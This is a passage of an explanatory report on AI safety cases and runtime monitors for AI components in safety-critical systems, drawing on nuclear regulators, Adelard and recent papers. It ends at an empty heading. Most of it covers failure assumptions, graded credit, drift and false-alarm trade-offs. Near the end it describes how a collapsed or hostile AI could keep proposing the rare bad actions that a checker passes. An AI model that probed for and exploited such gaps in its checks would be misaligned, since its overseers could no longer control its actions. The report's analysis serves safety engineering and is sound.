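CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI on a chart whose two axes are how significant a failure would be for safety or security and how autonomous the AI is. Examples from the delivery company make the chart's four regions easier to understand.

| | The AI informs or assists a person | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | A model suggests the order of deliveries and a dispatcher approves it | A model sets the order of deliveries |
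| Failure could seriously affect safety | A model proposes safe stopping places and an engineer checks them before use | An image model steers the robot past pedestrians |

In the bottom row, the main difference is whether anyone has time to check the output before the system acts on it. An engineer can spend a week checking the stopping places, although a missed mistake could still hurt someone. Nobody can check the image model's lists while the robot is moving, so either the model has to work or more reliable parts of the system have to make up for its failures.

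An AI application can look harmless and still add risk. The regulators imagine an AI system that studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip shuts down the reactor and places a demand on its protection system. If that system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one trip a year to three triples the expected number of failures, even though the AI has no connection to the protection system.

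Besides limiting the AI's inputs and outputs, the regulators recommend pairing it with the simplest technology that can stop its unknown failures from causing harm. They also want several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on one layer. They expect AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would be serious enough and conventional technology could not intervene.

### Three ways to make the case

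Adelard identifies three claims that can support the use of an AI component: the system can tolerate the component's failure, other parts of the system prevent the hazard, or the AI removes larger risks than it adds. A safety case may use different claims for different hazards. In Britain, operators must also show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which involves comparing the AI with the alternatives.

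**The system can tolerate the failure.** A program that looks for trends in a plant's records cannot cause an accident directly, but it can affect safety if an operator acts on those trends. The safety case therefore has to show that the program is independent of the safety functions, and the operator has to know that the output came from an AI.

An assessor may be able to accept the component if other parts of the system prevent the hazard. For example, an AI component might plan a robot arm's movements, and a conventional program might check each plan in simulation before the arm moves. Adelard suggests that even an AI with a high failure rate may be justifiable here, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one.

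However, the AI's failure rate still affects the result unless the checker is almost perfect. Suppose the checker accepts every good plan and rejects 99.9% of the dangerous ones. If nine plans in ten are dangerous, then out of 10,000 plans it accepts 1,000 good ones and nine dangerous ones, so about 0.9% of the plans that the arm carries out are dangerous. If only one plan in ten is dangerous, the figure is about 0.01%.

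**The AI removes larger risks.** Technicians handle some radioactive materials through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. A robot arm could spare them the radiation, but it might break the box. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that the risk of a break may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose.

This claim often depends on the missing failure rate. Suppose a successful use prevents an amount of harm b, a failure causes an amount h, and the AI fails with probability p. The AI does more good than harm if (1 − p)b > ph, which means

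p < b / (b + h).

If the arm just stops when it fails, and the delay does half as much harm as a success prevents, the AI is worthwhile as long as it fails less than 67% of the time. An assessor could accept that without measuring the failure rate precisely. If a failure breaks the box and does 1,000 times as much harm as a success prevents, the AI is worthwhile only if it fails less than 0.1% of the time, which no one can show.

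Better engineering can remove the need to know a component's failure rate. When ONR's sandbox considered a robotic glovebox, participants said the key change was to make the containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. The system can then tolerate the arm's failures, and the assessor no longer has to weigh them against the radiation dose in the safety case.

### Where the system may operate

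Each claim has to hold throughout the operating envelope, which should lie inside both of Adelard's regions: the effective region, where the model works, and the safe region. For the delivery robot, the envelope ends at 10 lux and the effective region ends at about 5 lux.

The safe region depends on the rest of the system as well as the model. At full speed, the robot needs a working image model to avoid people, so the safe region also ends at about 5 lux. If a separate limiter slows the robot enough for its ultrasonic sensors to stop it in time, the safe region extends into complete darkness, without any improvement in the model or new evidence about it.

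If the light falls briefly to 8 lux, the robot is outside its envelope but still inside the other two regions, and it may recover without intervention. Below 5 lux with the limiter on, the robot is safe but the model is useless, so the system should stop using the model. Below 5 lux at full speed, the robot is dangerous. In practice, engineers cannot draw the edge of the effective region this precisely, and Adelard warns that a model may also fail on odd cases well inside it.

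### A safety case for a valve

Suppose an AI component adjusts a valve that controls the flow of cooling water through a piece of equipment. The water arrives at up to 25°C, picks up at most 2,100 kilowatts of heat and must leave below 60°C. Each kilogram of water needs about 4.2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, so at a flow of m kilograms per second the water leaves at no more than

T = 25 + 2,100 / (4.2 × m).

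The pump can safely deliver up to 40 kilograms per second. Steel stops on the valve keep the flow between 20 and 35. At 20 the water leaves at no more than 50°C, and at 35 at no more than about 39°C. The safety case makes three claims:

- The flow cannot leave the range, because the steel stops block the valve whatever signal it receives.
- Every steady flow in the range is safe, because the water stays at or below 50°C and the pump stays below its limit.
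- Every sequence of changes within the range is safe. Gearing makes the valve take at least a minute to travel between the stops, which prevents pressure surges, and the pipes can withstand years of the largest temperature swings that the valve can cause.

Engineers could easily overlook the last claim, but it matters because, as Adelard explains, an AI component can be unusually sensitive to noise and may oscillate when its input is nearly constant. If the AI controlled two valves, the engineers would also have to show that every combination of positions was safe.

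None of these claims concerns the AI's accuracy. The flow stays between 20 and 35 kilograms per second even if the component collapses, drifts or receives malicious input. For the same reason, the safety case does not show that the AI is worth having. Adelard points out that a random number generator or a valve welded in place could pass the same test.

To justify the AI, the operator has to show a benefit over simpler options. Suppose the aim is to reduce temperature swings so that the pipes need less maintenance. In a trial, the average daily swing is 8°C with a fixed valve, 3°C with an ordinary thermostat and 2.5°C with the AI. The fair comparison is with the thermostat, and an improvement of half a degree may not justify retesting the AI after every update. If the swing with the thermostat were 7°C, the case for the AI would be strong.

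Evidence of the benefit can be weaker than evidence of safety, because if the trial is misleading, the operator spends more on maintenance but the water still leaves below 60°C.

### The case for assuming total failure

Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR's 2023 pilot recommended assuming "a probability of failure of the AI component set to 1" until someone finds a way to assess its uncertainty. This is the strictest form of the planning rule because it applies even inside the operating envelope.

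If engineers assume that the AI always fails, the rest of the system must be much more reliable. Suppose harm occurs only if both the AI and a separate guard fail, the two fail independently, and the target is at most one harmful event in 10,000 demands. Under this assumption, the guard may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If engineers could rely on the AI to fail no more than once in 100, a guard that failed once in 100 would be enough.

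One reason to accept this burden is that engineers usually cannot locate the threshold. There are too many combinations of conditions to test. An update can also move the threshold, because any change to the data, model or training process alters the component's behaviour in ways that Adelard says engineers cannot feasibly predict. This reason is weaker for a small model with two or three numerical inputs, because engineers might be able to test it across its whole range.

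Another reason is that, by definition, there is too little evidence outside the envelope to choose between partial credit and none. To trust the image model 60% at 7 lux, the delivery company would need many test pictures from streets at 7 lux. If it had them, it could also consider moving the edge of the envelope to 7 lux. There may be plenty of evidence inside the envelope, so this reason supports the planning rule better than it supports ONR's stricter version.

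### Does surviving total failure cover partial failure?

The remaining reason is that a system that can survive a component's total failure should also survive a partial failure. This can be false, though, because a component that half works may stay in use for longer.

Suppose the robot checks its image model against its ultrasonic sensors, which detect people only at close range. It does this for ten people at a time, and stops using the model if it missed at least five of them. A collapsed model that finds 5% of people almost certainly fails the first check, after missing nine or ten people. A weakened model that finds 70% has only a 15% chance of failing each check. It stays in use for an average of about 67 people and misses about 20 of them, roughly twice as many as the collapsed model.

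Partial failure can also mislead people. Operators will soon ignore a control-room assistant that starts giving absurd explanations for every alarm, but if it is right nine times out of ten, they will probably keep trusting it and follow it when it is wrong. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that even an advisory AI could pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. It classes plausible but wrong output as undetectable. Its table of risks leaves out the frequency of failures because this may be hard to determine.

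The reasoning holds if total failure means that the component may return any output, including the most misleading one. It holds for the valve, because the safety case covers every flow the AI could choose, and a partly working AI can only choose among the same flows. It does not hold for the robot with the ultrasonic check, because the robot's safety depends on noticing the failure. Designers who assume total failure should therefore plan for a component that gives the most harmful output, as well as for one that stops or produces nonsense.

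### Earning credit with evidence

The main objection to giving AI components no credit is that it wastes much of what they can do. If a conventional guard could judge every output of an AI, the operator could often use the guard's method and leave out the AI. For some tasks, no conventional guard exists. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the other vehicles on the road, which requires AI. Anyone who refuses to trust any AI component therefore cannot use a self-driving car.

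Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe a spectrum of safety cases, from those that take no credit for the AI components to those that rely on them fully. They favour designs near the no-credit end, in which guards that use some AI are themselves guarded by simpler or different ones, down to a last layer of conventional engineering. Engineers have used similar methods to include bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

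Evidence can justify giving a component more credit. If a component handles n demands without a failure, and the demands are independent and typical of future use, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure per demand is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound to the earlier target of one harmful event in 10,000 demands.

| Demands without a failure | Failure rate the evidence supports | What the guard must then achieve |
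|---|---|---|
| None | No claim | 1 failure in 10,000 |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 1 failure in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 failure in 10 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | No guard needed |

The first few hundred demands do the most to reduce how reliable the guard must be. But the calculation fails if one cause, such as darkness, disables both the AI and the guard. It also fails if conditions change, because 30,000 demands in June are weak evidence of performance in December. Test results apply only to the version tested, so each update may reset the count. If it does, a component that handles 100 demands a day and receives an update every 30 days never gets beyond 3,000.

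ONR recommends that operators begin with strict controls where they are very uncertain about an AI component's reliability, and relax them as they learn more about it. For example, if a plant that uses AI to sort radioactive waste can fail safely, its operators could count the AI's mistakes during early operation and use the results to decide which checks to keep. ONR advises operators to design this flexibility in from the start, since a plant built around permanent controls may be hard to change. It also suggests assessing each modification to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies, instead of repeating every test.

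Regulators seem less willing to relax the controls when the stakes are higher. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists considered an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. When they imagined using it to justify running a plant closer to its limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

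Graded credit and the planning rule can work together. Operating evidence supports trust in the component under the conditions where the operator gathered it, and the planning rule covers other conditions. Graded credit does conflict with ONR's stricter assumption, which allows no credit even where the operator has evidence.

### When the component gets worse slowly

British financial regulators assume that systems will fail and focus on whether services can continue. They require firms to identify their important services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the greatest disruption that the firm can accept. A bank might decide that customers must never be without payment services for more than a day.

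Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a tolerance measured only in hours of outage misses degradation, the characteristic failure of AI. In one of Shelby's examples, a lender's credit model starts to receive applications from a new group of customers. The model still processes every application on time, so the firm never breaches its tolerance, but the decisions become less and less accurate.

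Shelby's remedy is to set a tolerance for correctness as well as availability, and to fix in advance the point at which a degrading model counts as failed. Suppose a lender's model normally gets 2% of decisions wrong. Each week experts re-examine 200 recent decisions, and the lender treats the model as failed if they find ten or more mistakes. A model with its normal 2% error rate would reach that threshold in fewer than 1% of weeks. A model whose error rate had risen to 5% would reach it in about half of weeks, and one at 8% in about 95%.

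The decisions have to be recent. A fixed set of old applications would help to catch a supplier's change to the model, because the answers would change, but not a change in the customers, because the model would answer the old applications as before. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is also harder when a firm uses a model through an outside supplier's interface, since the firm can't see inside the model and the supplier may change it without notice.

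This approach assumes that AI fails gradually rather than suddenly, but it leads to a similar design. Both designs set a threshold beyond which the component is replaced with something else. Planners for sudden collapse look for that threshold in the component's behaviour, whereas Shelby's lender chooses one. A chosen threshold is easier to defend because it depends on how much harm the firm can accept, but it works only if the decline is slow enough for the weekly check to catch. If the model collapsed just after a check, the lender might make a week of bad decisions before the next one.

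### What laws and official guidance require

Few official texts require designers to assume that an AI component will fail completely, but many require some plan for its failure. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this. Article 14 covers human oversight, including a stop button or similar way to halt the system safely.

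These requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. According to Shelby, a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed this to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as power grids and waterworks. One of its four principles is to build oversight and fail-safe practices into systems that use AI.

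Aviation regulators are still developing rules for machine learning. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published guidance for machine learning that assists crews or works alongside them. The agency accepts that applicants may not be able to explain a model fully, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk. In 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* noted that the industry's guidelines were unfinished, and that existing guidance did not explain how to turn a numerical safety target into requirements for a model.

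In 2024 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety in general, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI and safety in road vehicles. The first is a technical report and the second a publicly available specification, so neither is a full international standard.

Vehicle rules come closer to the planning rule without singling out AI. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond, carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This applies whether the limit comes from a trained model, a dirty sensor or the end of the motorway.

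Financial firms already have binding duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and Shelby notes that it covers AI systems that support financial services. The transition period for Britain's operational resilience rules also ended in 2025. A British bank that uses AI in an important service must therefore show now, before the AI Act's later dates, that it can stay within its impact tolerance if the AI fails.

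## Can a monitor see the collapse in time?

A monitor can usually catch a collapse in time if it measures the cause directly, from outside the AI component, and leaves the fallback enough time to act. The delivery robot's light meter does this for darkness. Few other causes of collapse have a dedicated instrument, so most monitors must infer trouble from the component's inputs, outputs or internal state. These monitors miss some collapses, notice others too late and raise false alarms. With a given signal, engineers can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of another.

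### What a monitor can read

Adelard distinguishes monitors that read the component's surroundings, its outputs or its internal state.

An *environment monitor* checks that conditions are inside the operating envelope. The robot's light meter is one, and it works regardless of the image model's output. Such a monitor can miss a problem if it measures something different from what the model receives, as when the camera lens hazes over, or if nobody measures the condition causing the problem, such as low sun on wet paving. Adelard suggests narrowing the envelope to conditions that instruments can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing lamps and a sensor that confirms they are on. The strictest version allows the model to act only on inputs that engineers have already tested.

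A *behaviour monitor* checks outputs against fixed limits. The robot's monitor could reject a pedestrian moving at 90 kilometres an hour, or any route that leaves a mapped area. It doesn't need to know the right answer, so conventional software can make these checks. But it misses wrong answers that fall within the limits, and any sensible limits would allow an empty list of pedestrians. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests in which deliberately introduced faults made a car skip a required checkpoint, or reach it late, while driving safely. A monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, although it switched to its fallback almost three times per run.

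A *health monitor* reads the component's internal state, usually as a confidence value. Engineers can train the model to output this value, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or base it on whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The monitor is almost always part of the component or dependent on its outputs, so it shares the component's weaknesses. Adelard advises against treating the confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

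### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Because many collapses happen on inputs unlike the training data, engineers have tried to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. The simplest method uses confidence. Many image models give each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, then convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The monitor takes the largest p and raises an alarm if it is below a limit, such as 0.9. Suppose the robot's model labels each part of a picture "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "clear". In fog the scores might be 2, 1 and 1.5, so the largest p is about 0.51 and the alarm sounds. In the dark they might be 1, 0 and 5, which gives "clear" a confidence of 0.98, so there is no alarm even if someone is standing there. The formula only compares the possible answers with each other, so it doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training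 data.

A distance-based method tries to measure that. Engineers describe each training picture by a list of numbers x, and calculate the average list μ and a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* d of a new picture from the training data is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With only two numbers, such as brightness and contrast, this becomes

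d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²),

where a and b are how many standard deviations the picture's brightness and contrast lie from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. The table assumes ρ = 0.8 and an alarm at any distance above 3.

| Picture | Brightness (a) | Contrast (b) | Distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street at dusk | −2 | −1.5 | 2.0 | No |
| Street in fog | +1 | −2 | 4.8 | Yes |
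| Street in the dark | −4.4 | −4.5 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Person in a dark rain cape, daylight | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | No |

Neither the brightness nor the contrast of the foggy picture is extreme, but the combination is unusual because bright pictures usually have high contrast. The monitor doesn't flag the picture with the rain cape because the picture as a whole is ordinary, even if the model misses the person in it. Real monitors usually apply the formula to hundreds of the model's internal numbers, but a person the model misses may have little effect on those numbers either.

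The limit of 3 also causes false alarms. If brightness and contrast follow bell curves, about 1.1% of ordinary pictures lie beyond it. At two pictures a second, that is about 80 false alarms an hour.

Language models have a similar problem with questions outside their permitted subject. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites tests in which leading models with no separate monitor failed to recognise 12.24% of such questions when asked directly, and 70.72% when testers altered the questions to deceive them. The paper's worked example uses an assumed, not measured, miss rate of about 10% for a purpose-built monitor under non-adversarial conditions.

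For now, Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs. It recommends making the models more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when an unfamiliar input gets through. It also notes that some detection methods make the model's ordinary predictions less accurate.

### Monitors that share the component's blind spots

A monitor that learns from the same data as the component can fail on the same inputs. Suppose the training set contains a thousand night-time pictures in which the labellers could not see the pedestrians and marked the pavement as clear. The image model learns to return an empty list in the dark, and the distance-based monitor learns to treat dark pictures as familiar. If 30% of the model's failures come from flaws in the data like this one, and the monitor misses all of them, it catches only about 67% of all failures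 even if it catches 95% of the others.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) puts the problem into a formula. If engineers calibrate an alarm on n recorded failures, then

P(missed failure) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the miss rate they aimed for and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 5% and 99 recorded failures, the bound is 6% if failures in use are like those in the recordings. If 30% of them are of a kind that the recordings lack, TV is at least 0.3, and the bound rises to 36% or more. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would reduce only the small middle term.

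### Does anything change before the collapse?

A monitor might also look for changes that come before a collapse. Song and Cai's agents usually lost track of their simulated world about two steps before they first tried an impossible action, but this loss could be detected only with the simulator. In *World Model Science* (2026), agents' errors clustered in time more than independent errors would, so a burst of small errors may be a useful warning sign where software can check individual steps.

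In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for warning signs of collapse in agents that store notes from earlier tasks. A common theory is that the notes grow more alike until the agent can't retrieve the right one. The researchers chose 14 statistics in advance, including the average similarity between notes, and calculated them for 805 saved memories. None reliably changed before accuracy fell, although few cases allowed a comparison.

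They then trained classifiers on those statistics and applied them to agents working through up to 5,000 crafting tasks. The classifiers gave false alarms in 56.9% of judgements on memories that showed no collapse. After one agent's success had fallen to zero, the classifiers detected the failure in only 18% of judgements.

A much simpler measurement would have predicted that failure. The agent put its entire memory into every prompt, and the model accepted at most 272,000 tokens. The memory held 258,952 tokens after 2,000 tasks and 291,064 after 2,250, so it was growing by about 128 tokens per task. An operator could have calculated after task 2,000 that the memory would reach the limit about 100 tasks later. The agent was already performing poorly before then, succeeding on only 4% to 8% of tasks, but the method suits any component with a known capacity.

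An alarm can score well at detecting failures without giving early warning. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), researchers studied alarms that read a language model's internal activity to predict when its text would degenerate into a loop. When they kept only one token's alarm score per answer, usually from deep inside the loop, AUROC did not change but almost every early warning disappeared. One of their three alarms covered more than three times as much of the period before the loop as either of the others, but an engineer choosing by AUROC could have picked one of the other two.

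### Repeated answers and known answers

A monitor can also ask a component the same question several times, because a failing model may give different answers. But healthy agents' answers vary too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that two runs of a tool-using agent with no introduced fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. An alarm triggered by every disagreement would sound on 36.7% of healthy tasks. If one task in 100 came from a collapsed agent, and collapse always caused disagreement, fewer than 3% of the alarms would come from a collapsed agent. Some collapses, like the image model's collapse in the dark, cause no disagreement.

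A *canary test* gives a component in service an input with a known answer. Suppose the robot's software pastes ten pedestrians, one at a time, into live pictures and raises an alarm if the model misses at least three. A healthy model that finds 96% of pedestrians fails the test about 0.6% of the time. A collapsed model that finds 5% fails almost every time, and a weakened one that finds 70% fails about 62% of the time. The test therefore detects collapse more reliably than slow decline.

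Canary tests, which check the model on inputs with known answers, need to include the conditions that cause the collapse. Stored daylight pictures would reveal a corrupted model or a bad update, but the model would still identify the pedestrians in them correctly at midnight. Pasting a pedestrian into the live picture is better, provided the software darkens the figure to match the street. Otherwise, the model could pass the test by finding the bright figure while missing the real pedestrians. Detection also depends on how often the tests run. If the robot runs one every ten minutes, a collapse lasts five minutes on average before the next test begins.

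### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. A ball in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and eventually rolls away. Scientists call this slower recovery *critical slowing down* and look for it in ecosystems and the climate.

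In the simplest model, a fraction φ of any disturbance remains after each time step, and new random disturbances with variance σ² arrive at each step. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, is φ, and the variance of the readings is σ²/(1 − φ²). *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, describes how φ approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit as the system nears its threshold.

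| Autocorrelation (φ) | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

A monitor can calculate both quantities from a stream of readings without knowing how the system works. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested this on drones by cutting pieces off their propellers. One drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage. In 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds rose with the damage, even when the drone still flew normally. The signal was weak at 10% damage, where a reading was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. The method doesn't show how close a drone is to losing control, and it needs a healthy drone for comparison.

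van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, found the same pattern when they simulated a cart balancing a pole. As they made the pole harder to balance, median autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79 while the average error in the pole's angle barely changed. It reached 0.83 at the next setting. At the one after that, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

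These experiments used conventional controllers, not trained models. The evidence for AI is thinner. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used autocorrelation to judge how close simulated communities of language-model agents were to a tipping point. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) predicts slower recovery before cooperating agents stop coordinating, but the prediction is theoretical. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used a different kind of warning during training. Its rule combined three signs, including less varied choices by the agent, and flagged three collapses 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. None of this shows that a finished model recovers more slowly as its operating conditions approach a threshold.

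There is also reason to expect no such signal from many AI components, because critical slowing down requires a state that a disturbance can push away from its resting point. The robot's image model processes each picture separately, so it has no such state. An agent with a memory does have one, and so does a server with a queue. If a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30, it clears a backlog of 100 in 20 steps. If it receives 34, clearing the same backlog takes 100 steps. Operators could measure this recovery time after ordinary small surges.

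Even where the theory applies, the signal can be absent or hard to see. van Beers and colleagues do not expect it before an instantaneous fault. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that one class of abrupt collapse never produces the signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows mathematically that autocorrelation may be close to 1 even far from the threshold, and that recording the wrong variable can hide the change completely.

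### Alarms for drift and alarms for cliffs

Alarms that look for slow trends tend to miss a sudden collapse. Suppose the robot works ten hours a day, and darkness makes its image model collapse for 15 minutes, or 2.5% of the day. If the model finds 97% of pedestrians the rest of the time and 5% in the dark, the daily average falls only to 94.7%. An alarm that looks for a steady decline over eight weeks might treat that drop as noise. Even if it did go off, it would do so long after the robot had missed most pedestrians in the dark.

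Alarms for sudden change miss drift. If the alarm sounds when the detection rate falls by 20 percentage points within a minute, a model that loses two points a month will never trigger it, even though its detection rate falls from 98% to 74% of pedestrians in a year. Shelby compares drift to what engineers of distributed systems call grey failure, in which a component neither fully works nor fully fails.

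A system therefore needs both kinds of alarm, and the drift alarm should compare the model's current results with its results when it entered service. If engineers keep updating the baseline to last week's results, the alarm can miss a decline made up of small weekly losses.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Rare collapses make even a good monitor's alarms mostly false. Suppose a component collapses once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor detects 95% of collapses and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, it gives an average of 0.95 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are genuine is

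0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in a hundred. For half the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 hours.

An operator who dismisses every alarm from this monitor would be right 99% of the time. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore an AI sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine. If they do, the monitor's 95% detection rate does little good. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an AI system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation.

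Combining two monitors changes the figures. Suppose each behaves as above, their errors are independent, and a false alarm lasts one minute.

| Arrangement | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Collapses detected | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Alarm if either monitor trips | 200 | 99.75% | 0.5% |
| Alarm only if both trip | 0.03 | 90% | 96% |

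Requiring both monitors to agree makes the alarm believable but doubles the number of missed collapses. The improvement also depends on the monitors' false alarms being independent. If heavy rain sets off both, they will raise false alarms together at far more than the rate in the table.

### Setting the trip level

The *trip level* is the reading at which a monitor acts. Suppose the robot's light meter has random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 lux, and dusk halves the light every four minutes. The image model works at 5 lux but not at 4.

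| Trip level | Chance that one reading misses a true level of 4 lux | Usable time lost each dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lux | 25% | none |
| 7 lux | 2.3% | 2 minutes |
| 10 lux | 0.003% | 4 minutes |
| 20 lux | practically zero | 8 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 lux loses four minutes of service a day and almost eliminates missed readings, while raising it further to 20 adds almost no benefit. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out the extreme case, in which a monitor that lets no input through makes a neural network safe but useless. Choosing a threshold is easy here because a cheap instrument separates safe from unsafe conditions well. A distance or confidence score separates them less well, so each reduction in missed collapses means losing much more service.

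Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out when an alarm is worth acting on. In simplified form, stopping on alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × S / F,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, S is the cost saved by stopping a failed attempt early and F is the cost of a needless stop. If one attempt in ten fails, the monitor catches every failure, and S is a quarter of F, then f* is about 2.8%.

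One study tested monitors on two AI models that control robot arms, using a simulator that could return to any saved moment and try a different response. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. When set for a 5% false-alarm rate, a real monitor that triggered when the arm stopped making progress raised the cost of tasks above that of having no monitor. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but cost favoured them in none of 15.

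The result depends on how bad a failure is. In these simulations every failure was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the delivery robot's journeys involves a collapse, that the monitor catches 95% of collapses, and that an accident is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Then f* is about 9.5, far above 1, and stopping is worthwhile even if every journey includes a false alarm.

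An alarm's usefulness also depends on what the system can do after it. For one of the models, only 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. With a scripted recovery movement as an alternative, 34 did.

### Delay and the risk that remains

Reducing false alarms also delays genuine ones, because the monitor has to collect more evidence before it acts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a standard result from statistics to AI agents in finance. The expected delay, counted in readings, grows roughly as

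ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and D measures how clearly each reading distinguishes a collapse from normal operation. If a collapse shifts the readings by one standard deviation, D = 0.5. The delay is then about nine readings at α = 0.01 and 18 at α = 0.0001. At two readings a second, that is roughly five or nine seconds, and the robot in the earlier example had 2.2 seconds to start braking. If a collapse shifts the readings by three standard deviations, D = 4.5, and even the stricter setting needs only about one second. Finding a clearer signal therefore helps much more than adjusting the alarm.

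The permitted false alarm rate should also cover the whole period of use, because a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 independent checks. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor designed to keep the chance of any false alarm across all its checks below a chosen limit.

Engineers can combine these errors into an estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose a component collapses at a rate λ per hour, the monitor misses a fraction m of collapses, and a fraction L of the detected ones come too late for the fallback. For small values, the probability of an unprotected collapse in H hours is about

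λH × (m + (1 − m)L).

With one collapse in 10,000 hours, m = 5%, and 14% of detections coming too late, as calculated earlier for the robot at full speed, the risk over 1,000 hours is 0.1 × 0.183 ≈ 1.8%. At the lower speed almost no detections are late, and the risk falls to 0.5%. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek (2026) derived a more general bound from a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of delays.

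Bounds of this kind weaken the longer the system runs. If the chance of an unprotected failure is at most ε at each step, the chance of at least one in H steps is at most Hε, even if the failures are related. With ε at one in a million and two steps a second, the bound is 5.8% after eight hours. After about 139 hours it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. *AI Harness* (2026) adds that ε needs a justification from outside any one finite experiment, and that the sum can't include a type of failure the designers left out, because its probability is unknown.

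A bound on risk can sometimes hold regardless of how reliable the AI component is. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a checker approves or rejects each action the AI proposes, and the risk of carrying out a bad one depends only on the checker's error rate. The bound holds even if someone replaces the AI with a hostile one partway through. However, the checker's error rate has to hold for whichever bad action the AI chooses. Rejecting 99.9% of bad actions on average is not enough, because a collapsed or hostile AI might keep proposing the 0.1% that get through.

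### When the monitor's readings are wrong

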